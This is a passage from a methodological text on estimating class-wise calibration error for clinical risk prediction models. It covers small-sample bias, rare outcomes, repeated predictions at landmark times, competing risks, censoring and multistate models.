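Here $p_i$ is the predicted risk of patient *i* and $\hat{c}(p_i)$ is the height of the smooth curve at that risk, which estimates how often patients with this prediction have the event. If the curve is at 0.14 for a patient with a predicted risk of 0.10, that patient contributes 0.04. Patients with different predictions are no longer compared with one shared frequency, so their errors are less likely to cancel. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* applies the index to competing events, such as death from different causes, and adds two related measures.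 E50 is the median of the individual distances, and E90 is their 90th percentile. A large E90 with a small ICI means the predictions are good for most patients and poor for a few.

The estimated calibration index (ECI) averages the squared distances. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* uses a range of 0 to 100 and warns that models with an ECI as low as 1.67 have been poorly calibrated. On this scale, an ECI of 1.67 is an average squared distance of 0.0167. The square root of that is 0.13, so the typical error is about 13 percentage points. Some researchers divide the ECI by the value for a model that gives everyone the average risk, so published figures may be on different scales.

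With several outcomes, an evaluator can calculate the ICI for each class against the rest. *Distinguishing different psychiatric disorders using DDx-PRS* does this for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, major depression and people with none of them. Averaging the four values would give a smooth counterpart of SCE, but reporting them separately shows which class has the worst-calibrated probabilities.

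These indices depend on the smoother instead of the bins. A very stiff curve can average away opposite errors, as a wide bin does, and a very flexible one follows chance fluctuations. Where predictions are sparse, a few patients can pull the curve far from the diagonal. Smoothing can also be slow on large datasets. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a study from Ontario, used a formula with 100 bins instead of smoothing and called the result a version of the ICI. That formula is the binary ECE, so the result still depends on the bins.

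### Small samples make good models look bad

Chance alone produces gaps between predicted and observed frequencies. If 50 patients each have a true risk of 30% and the model predicts exactly 30%, the expected number of events is 15, but 12 or 18 would be unsurprising. Either result counts as an error of 0.06 in SCE.

The average size of such a gap follows from the binomial distribution. With *n* patients whose risk is *p*, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The average absolute deviation of a normal distribution is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap in a perfectly calibrated bin is therefore about

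$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

For 50 patients with a risk of 0.3, the expected absolute gap is 0.05. The gaps do not cancel across bins because SCE averages their absolute values. The next table gives the formula's results for a perfectly calibrated two-outcome model whose predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Patients | Expected SCE, 10 bins | Expected SCE, 20 bins |
|---|---|---|
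| 300 | 0.058 | 0.081 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| 3,000 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

The true error is zero in every row. A hospital that validated this model on 300 patients would probably report about three times the calibration error of a hospital that used 3,000, and readers might wrongly conclude that the model suited the second hospital better.

The ward example has only 100 patients. Applying the formula to each of its nine bins shows that a perfectly calibrated model making the same predictions would have an expected SCE of about 0.054. It would have an SCE of at least the observed 0.065 in roughly one sample in four. The data therefore provide little evidence that the model is miscalibrated. The model may overestimate the risk of death in group C, but the evidence for this comes from only 20 patients.

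The inflation depends on how well calibrated the model is, so subtracting 0.054 from 0.065 would not give the true error. When a bin's true gap is large, chance makes the observed gap too big about as often as too small, but when the true gap is zero, every chance deviation counts as an error. Roelofs and colleagues found the most inflation in perfectly calibrated models. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) derives an approximation with the same pattern and extends it to class-wise errors. The expected estimate falls as the test set grows, and it falls fastest for models with little true error, so on a small test set a well-calibrated model and a mediocre one can have similar estimated errors.

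Roelofs and colleagues simulated how many cases an evaluator needs to detect miscalibration with false alarms limited to 5%. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 cases. They used one family of calibration curves, spread the predictions evenly, and squared the gaps between predicted and observed rates, so these numbers are only a rough guide for a clinical study. Even so, many clinical validation sets are far too small to show that a model's error is as low as 2 points.

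An evaluator can simulate the SCE that a perfectly calibrated model would have on the same patients. Each simulation draws an outcome for every patient from that patient's predicted probabilities and then calculates SCE, and the evaluator repeats this thousands of times. If a patient's predicted probability of discharge is 0.74, about 74% of the simulations draw "discharged" for that patient. Kull and colleagues used this method to obtain the p-value of 0.017 reported earlier, with 170 of 10,000 simulated datasets having a higher error than the real one. Reporting the average simulated SCE next to the observed SCE would let readers see how much of the observed error chance could explain.

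A p-value from this procedure does not measure how badly calibrated a model is, because it also depends on the number of patients. A very large study can produce a tiny p-value for an unimportant error, and a high p-value in a small study may only mean that there were too few patients to detect miscalibration.

Lane recommends bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty of a calibration measure. The evaluator repeatedly draws patients at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. Each new sample adds random error to the error already in the data, which for SCE raises the expected gap in a calibrated bin by about 40%. The resulting interval can lie entirely above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, so evaluators should not use it to test for miscalibration.

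**Estimators that correct the inflation.** The debiased estimator subtracts from each squared gap the amount expected by chance, which is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})/(n-1)$ for a bin of *n* patients with observed frequency $\bar{y}$. In group C of the ward example, the gap for death is 0.22, and its square is 0.048. Subtracting 0.4 × 0.6 / 19, or 0.013, leaves 0.036, so the corrected gap is 0.19.

The debiasing formula divides by zero when a bin has one patient and is unstable when a bin has only a few. *h-calibration* (2025) therefore uses the correction with equal-count bins but not with equal-width ones, which is a limitation for SCE. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, the debiased estimator with equal-count bins was best for perfectly calibrated models, apart from a kernel method that did badly in realistic settings. The sweep method was better for models with realistic amounts of miscalibration.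 Evaluators do not know in advance which kind of model they are testing, but both estimators were less biased than the usual 15 equal-width bins.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) offer a different solution in *V-ECE*. They divide the patients into five parts and use four of them to fit a correction to the predicted probabilities. For each patient in the fifth part, they check only whether the correction would raise or lower the prediction. If the correction would raise it, they record the outcome (1 or 0) minus the prediction. If the correction would lower it, they record the prediction minus the outcome. They repeat this with each part held out in turn and average the results. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 0.10 have a true risk of 0.20. If the correction raises the prediction, these patients contribute 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 on average, which is the true gap. If it lowers the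 prediction, they contribute −0.10. Mistakes about the direction can therefore only lower the expected result.

The benchmark used the predictions of 176 binary classifiers, with 915 to 10,177 test cases each, and replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones so that the true calibration error was known. Most estimators that used the same cases to fit the calibration curve and measure the error, as binning does, overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets. Versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. The default version of V-ECE gave an estimate that was typically 84% of the true error. A simpler version, which fits a smooth correction with a few parameters, was slightly more accurate for absolute gaps. Ordinary equal-count binning did about as well as the default version, although it usually overestimated the error.

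An evaluator could estimate the same quantity as SCE by applying the binary version of V-ECE to each outcome and averaging the results. Reporting both would be informative because SCE usually overestimates calibration error and V-ECE usually underestimates it. The benchmark is limited, however, because its "true" probabilities came from another model fitted to real data and many of the binary classifiers had very little error to measure.

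**Kernel estimators** replace bins with weighted averages in which cases with similar predictions count most. The evidence for them is mixed. Posocco and Bonnefoy's kernel method was the best at almost every sample size for the most likely class, but not for class-wise error, perhaps because many class probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Roelofs and colleagues found that a different kernel method was much more biased than any binned estimator on realistic predictions. In the multi-class part of Berta and colleagues' benchmark, a third kernel method overestimated calibration error in 99% of datasets.

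Posocco and Bonnefoy advise against evaluating calibration with any estimator on a dataset as small as the smallest they tested.

### Many classes and rare outcomes

Small samples raise SCE, but a large number of classes lowers it. SCE cannot exceed 2/*K* for *K* classes (see the previous section). Each class also has its own limit, which is much lower for rare outcomes.

The gap between two positive numbers cannot exceed their sum, so in every bin

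$$\lvert \mathrm{acc}(b,k)-\mathrm{conf}(b,k)\rvert \le \mathrm{acc}(b,k)+\mathrm{conf}(b,k)$$

In each bin, the absolute difference between the observed frequency of a class and its mean predicted probability is at most their sum, because neither is negative. The class error is the average of these differences across bins, weighted by each bin's share of patients. With the same weights, the observed frequencies average to the prevalence of the class, and the bin predictions average to its overall mean predicted probability. The class error is therefore at most the prevalence plus the overall mean predicted probability.

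For a disease with a prevalence of 1% and a mean prediction of 1%, the class error cannot exceed 0.02. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease, and the model gives a 50% risk to 200 patients who don't have it and zero risk to everyone else, including all 100 who do. The flagged patients contribute 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01 to the class error, and the missed cases contribute another 0.01. If the model covers ten diagnoses, this complete failure adds 0.002 to SCE. An error of three percentage points in every patient's predicted risk of a common diagnosis would add more, 0.003.

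The O:E ratio does not reveal the failure either, because the observed and expected numbers of cases are both 100. Dividing each class error by its limit is a simple check, though not a standard measure. For the rare disease, this gives 0.02 / 0.02, or 100%. In the ward example, the class error is 5% of the limit for discharge (1.03), 12% for remaining in hospital (0.64) and 21% for death (0.33). Death has the largest error relative to its limit, although remaining in hospital has the largest absolute error. Chance also inflates this percentage, particularly for rare outcomes, so it needs the same comparison with simulated data.

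The 2/*K* limit is also useful for checking published results. Kull and colleagues give a formula that divides by the number of classes, but their table lists errors between 0.17 and 0.47 for classifiers with 100 classes, where the largest possible average is 0.02. The values must be sums over the classes, and the averages would be 0.0017 to 0.0047. A reader who compared the table with SCE values from another paper would think these classifiers were a hundred times worse calibrated than they are.

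### Correct for each outcome, wrong for every patient

Because SCE measures calibration separately for each class, it can be zero even when every set of probabilities is wrong. For example, a model might predict death, a continued hospital stay or discharge. It assigns them the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one of the six possible orders, and uses each order for the same number of patients.

| Predicted: died, in hospital, discharged | True rates: died, in hospital, discharged |
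|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.0, 0.6 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 |

Two groups have a predicted death risk of 0.1. In one, 20% of patients die and in the other none do, an average of 10%, so the predicted risk appears correct. The errors also cancel among groups with predicted death risks of 0.3 and 0.6, and among groups with the same predicted probability of a continued stay. The probabilities of discharge are correct, so SCE is zero. The ECE of the most likely class is also zero, because that class always has a predicted probability of 0.6 and is correct 60% of the time. Yet in every row, the probabilities of death and of a continued stay are each wrong by ten percentage points.

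A clinician who saw all three predicted probabilities could be misled. Two patients with a predicted death risk of 10% would seem equally likely to die, but the actual risk is 20% for the one more likely to stay in hospital and zero for the one more likely to go home.

*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) contains a similar three-class example. Gruber and Buettner proved that, with three classes, the error of the whole set of probabilities can be at least 0.81 when the class-wise error is zero, on a scale whose maximum is 1.41. They measured this error as the square root of the average squared distance between predicted and true probabilities. They also proved that if the whole set is calibrated, each class is calibrated, and so is the probability of the most likely class. SCE is therefore a stricter check than the usual ECE, but it is still incomplete.

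With four or more outcomes, class-wise calibration does not guarantee that sums of probabilities are calibrated. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, discuss a model that assigns one of four grades to a tumour. The predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) have the same highest probability, but the chance of a grade 3 or 4 tumour is 20% in the first and 40% in the second, which could affect how aggressively doctors treat the patient. When a treatment decision depends on a combination of outcomes, the evaluator should add up their probabilities and check the calibration of the total.

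Binning patients by all their predicted probabilities at once would solve the problem, but the number of bins grows quickly with the number of classes, and most would have few patients or none. Widmann and colleagues' kernel calibration error avoids bins by comparing pairs of patients. For each patient, it calculates the difference between the outcome (1 for what happened, 0 for everything else) and the predicted probabilities. It then multiplies the two patients' differences together and averages the results over pairs, giving more weight to pairs with similar predictions. The average is zero apart from chance if the model is calibrated, and positive if patients with similar predictions tend to have errors in the same direction.

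With suitable weights, the true kernel calibration error is zero only when the whole set of probabilities is calibrated, and its square can be estimated without bias. Its main drawback is that its values have no natural unit, so a value of 0.02 does not mean that the probabilities are off by two percentage points. The authors therefore recommend using it to test whether a model is calibrated.

A simpler check is to group patients with similar predicted risks of death by their predicted chance of discharge. In the example above, this separates the group in which 20% die from the group in which nobody does. The same approach works for patient characteristics that the predictions may not fully reflect. Van Calster and colleagues drew separate calibration curves for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, by menopausal status. Each split leaves fewer patients per group, so the evaluator should choose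 a few clinically important splits in advance.

### The direction of the error

SCE does not show whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk, and the difference matters clinically. A patient whose risk of death is underestimated may go home too early, and one whose risk is overestimated may receive unnecessary treatment.

Removing the absolute values would not reveal the direction of the error, because the signed errors sum to zero across classes for any model. This happens because each patient's predicted probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one outcome occurs. In the ward example, the mean predicted risk of death is too high by 0.068, while the mean predicted probabilities of remaining in hospital and of discharge are too low by 0.018 and 0.050. Direction therefore has to be reported separately for each outcome.

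Even within one outcome, averaging signed errors can hide miscalibration. The predicted probability of remaining in hospital was too low by only 0.018 on average, because an overestimate in group A partly offset underestimates in groups B and C. The overestimate contributed 0.030 and the underestimates 0.048, for a class error of 0.078.

Berta and colleagues make a similar division with V-ECE, but into overconfidence and underconfidence. A model is overconfident when it gives too high a probability to the outcome it considers more likely, so an overconfident model can either underestimate or overestimate risk. A model that predicts a 10% risk of death when the true risk is 20% is overconfident in survival and underestimates the risk of death. One that predicts 90% when the true risk is 80% is also overconfident, but overestimates the risk. A clinical report should state which outcome's probability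 was too high or too low.

A calibration curve for each outcome shows all of this at once. Kull and colleagues recommend drawing one for every class. In their image classifier, the corrected probabilities were too low for one class and too high for another, and a correction based on a single number could not fix both. Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration curves with confidence intervals the key tool for assessing calibration, partly because the same model can overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones. If a model has too many outcomes to show every curve, such as 100 diagnoses, the evaluator can show the curves for the most dangerous diagnoses and for those with the largest errors relative to their limits.

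## Predictions repeated over time

Many hospital models recalculate their probabilities every few hours or every day, and clinic models often do so at each visit. Calibration can change over time because the patients still in hospital after a week differ from the full group admitted, and the model has more data about them. *Machine learning-based dynamic mortality prediction after traumatic brain injury* warns that assessing such a model's AUROC and calibration at one arbitrary time would be misleading. For the simpler of its two models, AUROC rose from 0.67 on day one to 0.81 on day five.

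### One row per patient and landmark time

The landmark time is the moment in a patient's course when the model makes a prediction, and the horizon is how far ahead it predicts. The evaluator needs a dataset with one row for each patient at each landmark time. The table shows three invented patients. On days 1, 4 and 7, a model predicts where each will be seven days later.

| Patient | Landmark day | Discharged | In hospital | Died | State 7 days later |
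|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | In hospital |
| A | 4 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.07 | Discharged |
| A | 7 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Discharged |
| B | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Died |
| B | 4 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Died |
| C | 1 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | Discharged |

Patient A goes home on day 10. Patient B dies on day 6 and patient C goes home on day 3, so they have no rows after those days.

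For landmark time *t* and horizon *h*, SCE is the usual formula applied only to the rows for that landmark time:

$$\mathrm{SCE}(t,h)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_{bk}(t,h)}{N(t)}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}(b,k;t,h)-\mathrm{conf}(b,k;t,h)\rvert$$

*N*(*t*) is the number of patients still at risk at time *t*. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings but apply only to predictions made at *t* for horizon *h*. SCE(1, 7) uses three rows of the table, SCE(4, 7) uses two and SCE(7, 7) uses one. If the model has only one horizon, SCE(*t*) is enough. A pooled SCE puts all six rows into one set of bins, regardless of landmark time.

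*Landmark Proportional Subdistribution Hazards Models for Dynamic Prediction of Cumulative Incidence Functions* (2019) indexes the Brier score, the O:E ratio and AUROC by landmark time and horizon in the same way. In other work *t* can mean calendar time, as in *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026), which defines an ECE(*t*) that tracks a model's calibration drift in the months after deployment.

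The evaluator has to know which outcome the model predicts. A patient who develops an infection on day 3 and dies on day 5 counts as infected if the outcome is the first event within the week, but as dead if it is the patient's state at the end of the week. The prediction horizon also needs to be fixed. *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 16 models for catheter infections, only one of which had a fixed horizon. The other 15 predicted infection at any time during the admission, so the period covered by a prediction depended on how long the patient stayed.

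Some models instead predict outcomes up to a fixed day. A prediction up to day 20 covers 20 days when made on admission but only 12 when made on day 8. A difference in SCE between those landmark times could therefore be due to the difference in horizon.

### How pooling hides errors

Suppose a model predicts a 0.24 risk of death for each of 100 patients on day 1, and 14 of them die. On day 7 it predicts the same risk for each of another 100 patients, and 34 die. Overall, 48 of the 200 patients (24%) die, so the pooled SCE is zero. But the predicted risk was 0.10 too high on day 1 and 0.10 too low on day 7, so SCE(1) and SCE(7) are both 0.10. If the predictions were perfectly calibrated, chance alone would produce an average gap of only about 0.034 in a group of 100.

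As in the previous section, these are opposite errors in the same bin. Here, narrower bins would not reveal them because all 200 predictions are identical, and the errors appear only when the days are separated. With the same bins throughout, the pooled SCE is at most the average of the SCE(*t*) values, weighted by the number of rows at each landmark time, and it can be much smaller.

### Patients with many rows

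Pooling also gives the most influence to the patients who stay longest. If 90 patients stay for 2 days and 10 stay for 30 days, daily predictions produce 180 rows from the first group and 300 from the second, so a tenth of the patients supply 62.5% of the rows. Suppose the outcome is binary and the predicted risks are too low by 0.02 for the short-stay patients and 0.12 for the long-stay patients. The pooled SCE is 0.375 × 0.02 + 0.625 × 0.12, or about 0.083, although the error is 0.02 for nine patients in ten.

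Reporting SCE by landmark time avoids the problem because each patient contributes at most one row to each result. On days 1 and 2 all 100 patients count equally, and from day 3 the results describe only the ten who remain.

To get a single number, an evaluator can weight each row by 1 divided by the patient's number of rows, so that every patient has the same total weight. In the example this gives 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.03. This weighted figure describes the average patient, unlike the pooled figure, which describes the average prediction that staff see.

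However, weighting by patient can badly distort measured calibration when the outcome affects the number of rows per patient. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk of dying within a day, and 20 die. The next day it correctly gives the remaining 80 a 20% risk, and 16 die. Without weighting, there are 36 deaths in 180 rows, or 20%, which matches the predictions. With weighting, the 20 patients who died on the first day have one row each with a weight of 1, while the other 80 have two rows each with a weight of one half. The weighted number of deaths is then 20 + 8 = 28 out of a total weight of 100, or 28%, so the model appears to underestimate risk by eight percentage points.

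Patient weights are therefore safest when the number of predictions does not depend on what happens to the patient, for example when everybody attends the same fixed number of scheduled visits. For hospital stays, it is better to average the SCE(*t*) values with weights chosen in advance for each landmark time. All patients at risk on a given day then get equal weight, so the weighting cannot make a perfect model appear miscalibrated in this way.

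Another way to give patients equal influence is to use one prediction from each. For their benchmark in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025) sample a single prediction time per patient episode, chosen so that patients with and without the event have similar lengths of stay up to the prediction. This prevents a model from scoring well from length of stay alone. The sampling would be a problem for calibration, because the choice of predictions depends on the outcome and can change the observed event frequencies.

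The benchmark also measures how much a patient's predicted risk changes between predictions made less than ten minutes apart. SCE(*t*) does not capture this because it does not compare predictions for the same patient. A model could be well calibrated at every landmark time and still give an individual patient an erratic series of predicted risks.

**Confidence intervals.** Rows from the same patient are not independent. If 100 patients each have 30 daily predictions of death before discharge, there are 3,000 rows but only 100 outcomes. For a constant true risk of 30%, chance produces an average gap of about 0.037 between the predicted and observed risk. Treating the rows as 3,000 separate patients would give an expected gap of less than 0.007.

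The evaluator should therefore resample whole patients, so that each bootstrap sample includes all the rows from all the admissions of every patient drawn. The resulting interval still has the upward bias described in the previous section, but it reflects the real number of patients.

The same rule applies to splitting data into training and test sets. Gao and colleagues kept all the landmark times and catheter episodes from one admission on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a model could be trained on one day of a patient's stay and tested on the next.

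The previous section's simulation of a perfectly calibrated model works unchanged for a single landmark time, but not for pooled rows if the program draws each row's outcome separately. A patient who dies on day 8 has died within seven days of every landmark from day 1 to day 7, and independent draws would not preserve this dependence between rows.

### Who is still at risk

SCE(*t*) includes only patients who are still in hospital and have not had the outcome by time *t*. SCE(1) and SCE(7) therefore describe different groups of patients, and a change between them may come from the patients as well as the model. It would be a mistake to make the groups comparable by computing SCE(1) only for patients who were still there on day 7, because the day-1 predictions also covered patients who died or went home in the first week, and nobody knew on day 1 which patients those would be.

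The risk set usually shrinks quickly. Of the 30,862 catheter episodes in the study by Gao and colleagues, only 872 (2.8%) remained at risk after day 30. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same episodes but presents results only up to day 14 because later days had too few infections.

Small samples inflate SCE, so a plot of SCE(*t*) would rise as patients went home and the sample shrank, even if calibration stayed the same. A reader could mistake this rise for worsening calibration. Plotting the simulated SCE of a perfect model on the same graph would prevent that mistake. Combining neighbouring days, such as days 8 to 14, gives more rows but brings back some of the problems of pooling.

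Rare events also make calibration hard to estimate at early times. In *PROMISE-AD*, Lyu, Hudson and colleagues (2026) predicted progression from normal cognition to mild cognitive impairment at one, two, three and five years. Of the 53 people in their test set, one had progressed by one year and six by five years. They call the calibration results for these horizons exploratory. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) reports the calibration slope and intercept at each stage of data collection, averaged over 1,000 random splits. In an intensive care dataset with 8.6% mortality, the slopes and intercepts were unstable at the early stages.

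### Competing outcomes

In the catheter data, death and discharge compete with infection, so there are four possible states after seven days: infection, death or palliative care, discharge or catheter removal, and none of these. If a model predicts all four, the evaluator can compute an ordinary SCE with *K* = 4. If only infection matters, the evaluator can count the other three as non-events and compute the class error for infection.

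The evaluator must not treat discharged patients as if their outcome were unknown. Suppose 50 of 100 patients go home on the first day without an infection, and 5 of the other 50 become infected. The risk on admission was 5%. Removing the discharged patients gives a risk of 10%, which is the risk if nobody had gone home. A model that correctly predicted 5% would then seem to underestimate risk by half.

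Analysts build this mistake into the model itself when they use Cox regression, a common method for time-to-event data, and treat discharge and death as ordinary loss to follow-up. Gao and colleagues included two such models to show the effect. For predictions at catheter onset, the Cox models had O:E ratios of 0.58 and 0.60, so they predicted about 1.7 times as many infections as occurred. The six other models, including plain logistic regressions that counted discharge and death as non-events, had ratios between 1.01 and 1.05. The Cox models also ranked patients less well, with AUROCs of about 0.65 compared with 0.71 to 0.72 for the others.

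SCE could easily miss such an error. Only 1.3% of catheter episodes led to an infection within a week, so an O:E ratio of 0.58 implies an average predicted risk of about 2.2%. This overestimate of 0.9 percentage points would add only about 0.002 to SCE through the infection class in a model with four outcomes. The evaluator needs the class error and the O:E ratio for infection at each landmark time.

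### Patients whose outcome is unknown

Hospital records usually show how every stay ended, so outcomes during the stay are rarely missing. Outcomes after discharge may be missing because a patient moves away or the study ends before the prediction horizon. Such patients are called censored, and leaving them out gives the wrong outcome frequencies even if censoring happens completely at random.

For example, a model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk of death within 30 days. Twenty die in the first week, and 40 of the 80 survivors are lost to follow-up at random in the second. All the deaths happened before the losses, so an evaluator who drops the lost patients removes only survivors and finds a death rate of 20 out of 60, or 33%.

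One remedy is to weight the patients whose outcomes are known so that they also represent those lost to follow-up. Each patient's weight is 1 divided by the probability of remaining under observation until the outcome was known. The 40 fully observed survivors had a 50% chance of remaining under observation, so each counts twice. The 20 patients who died had a 100% chance of remaining under observation until death, so each counts once. The weighted frequency of death is 20 / (20 + 80), which is the correct 20%.

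With these weights, the class error becomes

$$E_k(t,h)=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Bigl\lvert \sum_{i\in b} w_i\,(y_{ik}-p_{ik})\Bigr\rvert$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of patient *i* (zero if censored), *W* is the sum of the weights, $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class *k*, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 if the patient had that outcome and 0 otherwise. If nobody is censored, all the weights are 1 and this is the ordinary class error.

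For repeated predictions, the censoring weights should be calculated afresh from each landmark time onward. Patients at risk on day 7 have not been censored before then, so the relevant probability is that of remaining under observation from day 7 to the horizon. *Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times* (2026) takes this approach, estimating the weights separately among the patients still at risk at each landmark time. It assumes that censoring does not depend on patient characteristics. If sicker patients are more likely to be lost to follow-up, the evaluator has to include the relevant patient characteristics when estimating the weights.

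**Pseudo-observations.** The second remedy replaces each patient's outcome with a number that can be calculated even for censored patients. The evaluator estimates the risk in the whole group, $\hat\theta$, using a method that allows for censoring, and then estimates it again without patient *i*. The pseudo-observation is

$$\hat\theta_i = n\hat\theta-(n-1)\hat\theta_{-i}$$

where *n* is the number of patients and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is the estimate without patient *i*. If 20 of 100 patients die and nobody is censored, a patient who died gets 100 × 0.20 − 99 × (19/99) = 1, and a survivor gets 0. Censoring produces other values, which are not restricted to the range from 0 to 1. The evaluator uses the mean pseudo-observation in each bin as the observed frequency.

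With competing outcomes, the estimate of $\hat\theta$ should come from the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which gives the probability of being in each of several states over time. The Kaplan–Meier estimator would treat discharge or death from another cause as censoring and repeat the mistake described above.

### Calibration curves for multistate models

A multistate model describes how patients move between states, for example from a ward to intensive care, back to the ward and then home. It predicts the probability that a patient will be in each state at a later time, given the current state. SCE applies to these probabilities too, but the evaluator should separate patients by current state as well as by landmark time. Otherwise, overestimated risks on the ward could offset underestimated risks in intensive care.

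*Calibration plots for multistate risk predictions models* (Pate, Sperrin and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to check the calibration of such models. The first fits a smooth curve for each state to a yes-or-no outcome, with weights to account for censoring. The second fits the curve to pseudo-observations. The third fits all the states together in a weighted multinomial regression, so that each patient's estimated observed probabilities sum to 1.

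They tested these methods on simulated breast cancer patients who could have a local recurrence, distant metastases, or both, and who could die. A typical patient had a 40% chance of being censored within seven years. With 200,000 patients and random censoring, all three methods recovered the true calibration curves. When censoring depended strongly on the patients' risk factors, the curves were biased mainly where there were few predictions. A poorly specified model for the weights had little effect on the estimates of mean calibration, but leaving the weights out greatly increased the bias.

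The third method, the multinomial one, can detect errors that the other two can't. Those two, like SCE, compare one state at a time with all the others, so errors that cancel among patients with the same predicted probability of that state don't show up. The multinomial method can give two such patients different observed probabilities, so it produces a scatter of points instead of a curve. A wide scatter shows that the errors depend on the predicted probabilities of the other states.

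Pate and colleagues found this in real data. They predicted cardiovascular disease, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease over ten years in people aged 65 or older, developing one model on 5,000 people and another on 100,000. When they checked both models on a further 100,000 people, the calibration curves looked similar, but the scatter differed noticeably and indicated that the model developed on the larger sample was better calibrated. All their predictions started from the beginning of follow-up, when everybody was in the same state. They suggest using landmark times for later predictions but did not test this.

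For outcomes with a natural order, an evaluator can check the predicted probability of exceeding each threshold instead of the probability of each separate state. *Mining the contribution of intensive care clinical course to outcome* predicts recovery on a graded scale six months after a brain injury. For each time after admission to intensive care, it reports a calibration slope for the probability of exceeding each grade.

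### Results from clinical studies

Clinical studies that report SCE or class-wise ECE separately for each landmark time are very hard to find, and none of the studies described here does so. *APRICOT-Mamba* comes closest in design. It predicts every four hours whether an intensive care patient will be stable, unstable, discharged or dead, and assesses calibration with the Brier score and a calibration curve. Some of its AUROCs use the highest risk predicted during a patient's stay. This is reasonable for ranking patients, but the maximum of many four-hour risks is not the probability of an event during the stay, so SCE should not be computed from it.

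Evidence about calibration over time therefore comes from other measures. The catheter study by Gao and colleagues is the most detailed. It used records from one Belgian hospital in 2012 and 2013, updated its prediction of the seven-day risk of infection daily from day 0 to day 30, and repeated the random split into training and test data 100 times. Most of its models were "supermodels", each of which was a single model fitted to the stacked rows from all landmark times. The researchers assessed only the probability of infection, using the calibration slope, the O:E ratio and the ECI.

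AUROC for the supermodels other than Cox peaked at 0.74 to 0.75 on day 5. Their calibration slopes were above 1 in the first week, meaning the predicted risks were too close to the average, and below 1 later, meaning they were too extreme. Calibration plots for one of the best models suggested that it underestimated risks between 0.02 and 0.07 early on and overestimated risks above 0.05 later. Errors for predictions between 0.05 and 0.07 would therefore partly cancel in a pooled SCE. Fitting a separate model for each day did not help. Those models had slopes below 1 throughout, probably because each was fitted to too few patients.

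A companion study of the same problem with random forests, *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction* (part 2), reports the E:O ratio, the inverse of the first study's O:E ratio. A value above 1 therefore means that the model overestimated risk, whereas in the first study it means that the model underestimated risk.

In *Learning and Predicting from Dynamic Models for COVID-19 Patient Monitoring*, Wang, Bowring and colleagues (2021) studied 1,678 patients admitted to the Johns Hopkins hospitals early in the pandemic. They used two models at days 0, 2, 4 and 8 to predict discharge, ventilation and death up to day 20. The prospective model followed patients forward from admission, and the retrospective model described how their measurements changed as an event approached. They assessed calibration by comparing the predicted and observed numbers of events over time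 with a chi-square statistic, scaled so that a well-calibrated model should score about 1.

| Landmark day | Prospective: AUROC | Prospective: chi-square | Retrospective: AUROC | Retrospective: chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 14.38 | 0.85 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 8.72 | 0.84 | 33.08 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 10.34 | 0.87 | 6.99 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 7.80 | 0.86 | 4.02 |

Between days 0 and 2, the AUROC of the retrospective model barely changed, but its chi-square rose from 1.82 to 33.08. On day 2, the model predicted too few discharges after day 10. The AUROC did not reflect this error, partly because it measured only how well the model separated discharge from ventilation or death. The chi-square values show that calibration varied, but not by how many percentage points, and they depend on the number of patients, which fell over time. They also compare total numbers of events, so they could miss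 errors that cancel out between high-risk and low-risk patients.

In *Peripheral immune-inflammatory markers associated with intracranial progression-free survival after Gamma Knife radiosurgery*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined several horizons instead of several landmark times. Their model made one prediction before treatment for patients with lung cancer that had spread to the brain. The outcome was death or tumour growth in the brain, whichever came first, and no patients were censored. The researchers used the 89 patients with complete data and corrected the model's results for overfitting with 1,000 bootstrap samples.

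| Horizon | AUROC | Calibration slope | Brier score | Patients still event-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.78 | 1.09 | 0.187 | 59.6% |
| 12 months | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.144 | 19.2% |
| 18 months | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.080 | 9.6% |

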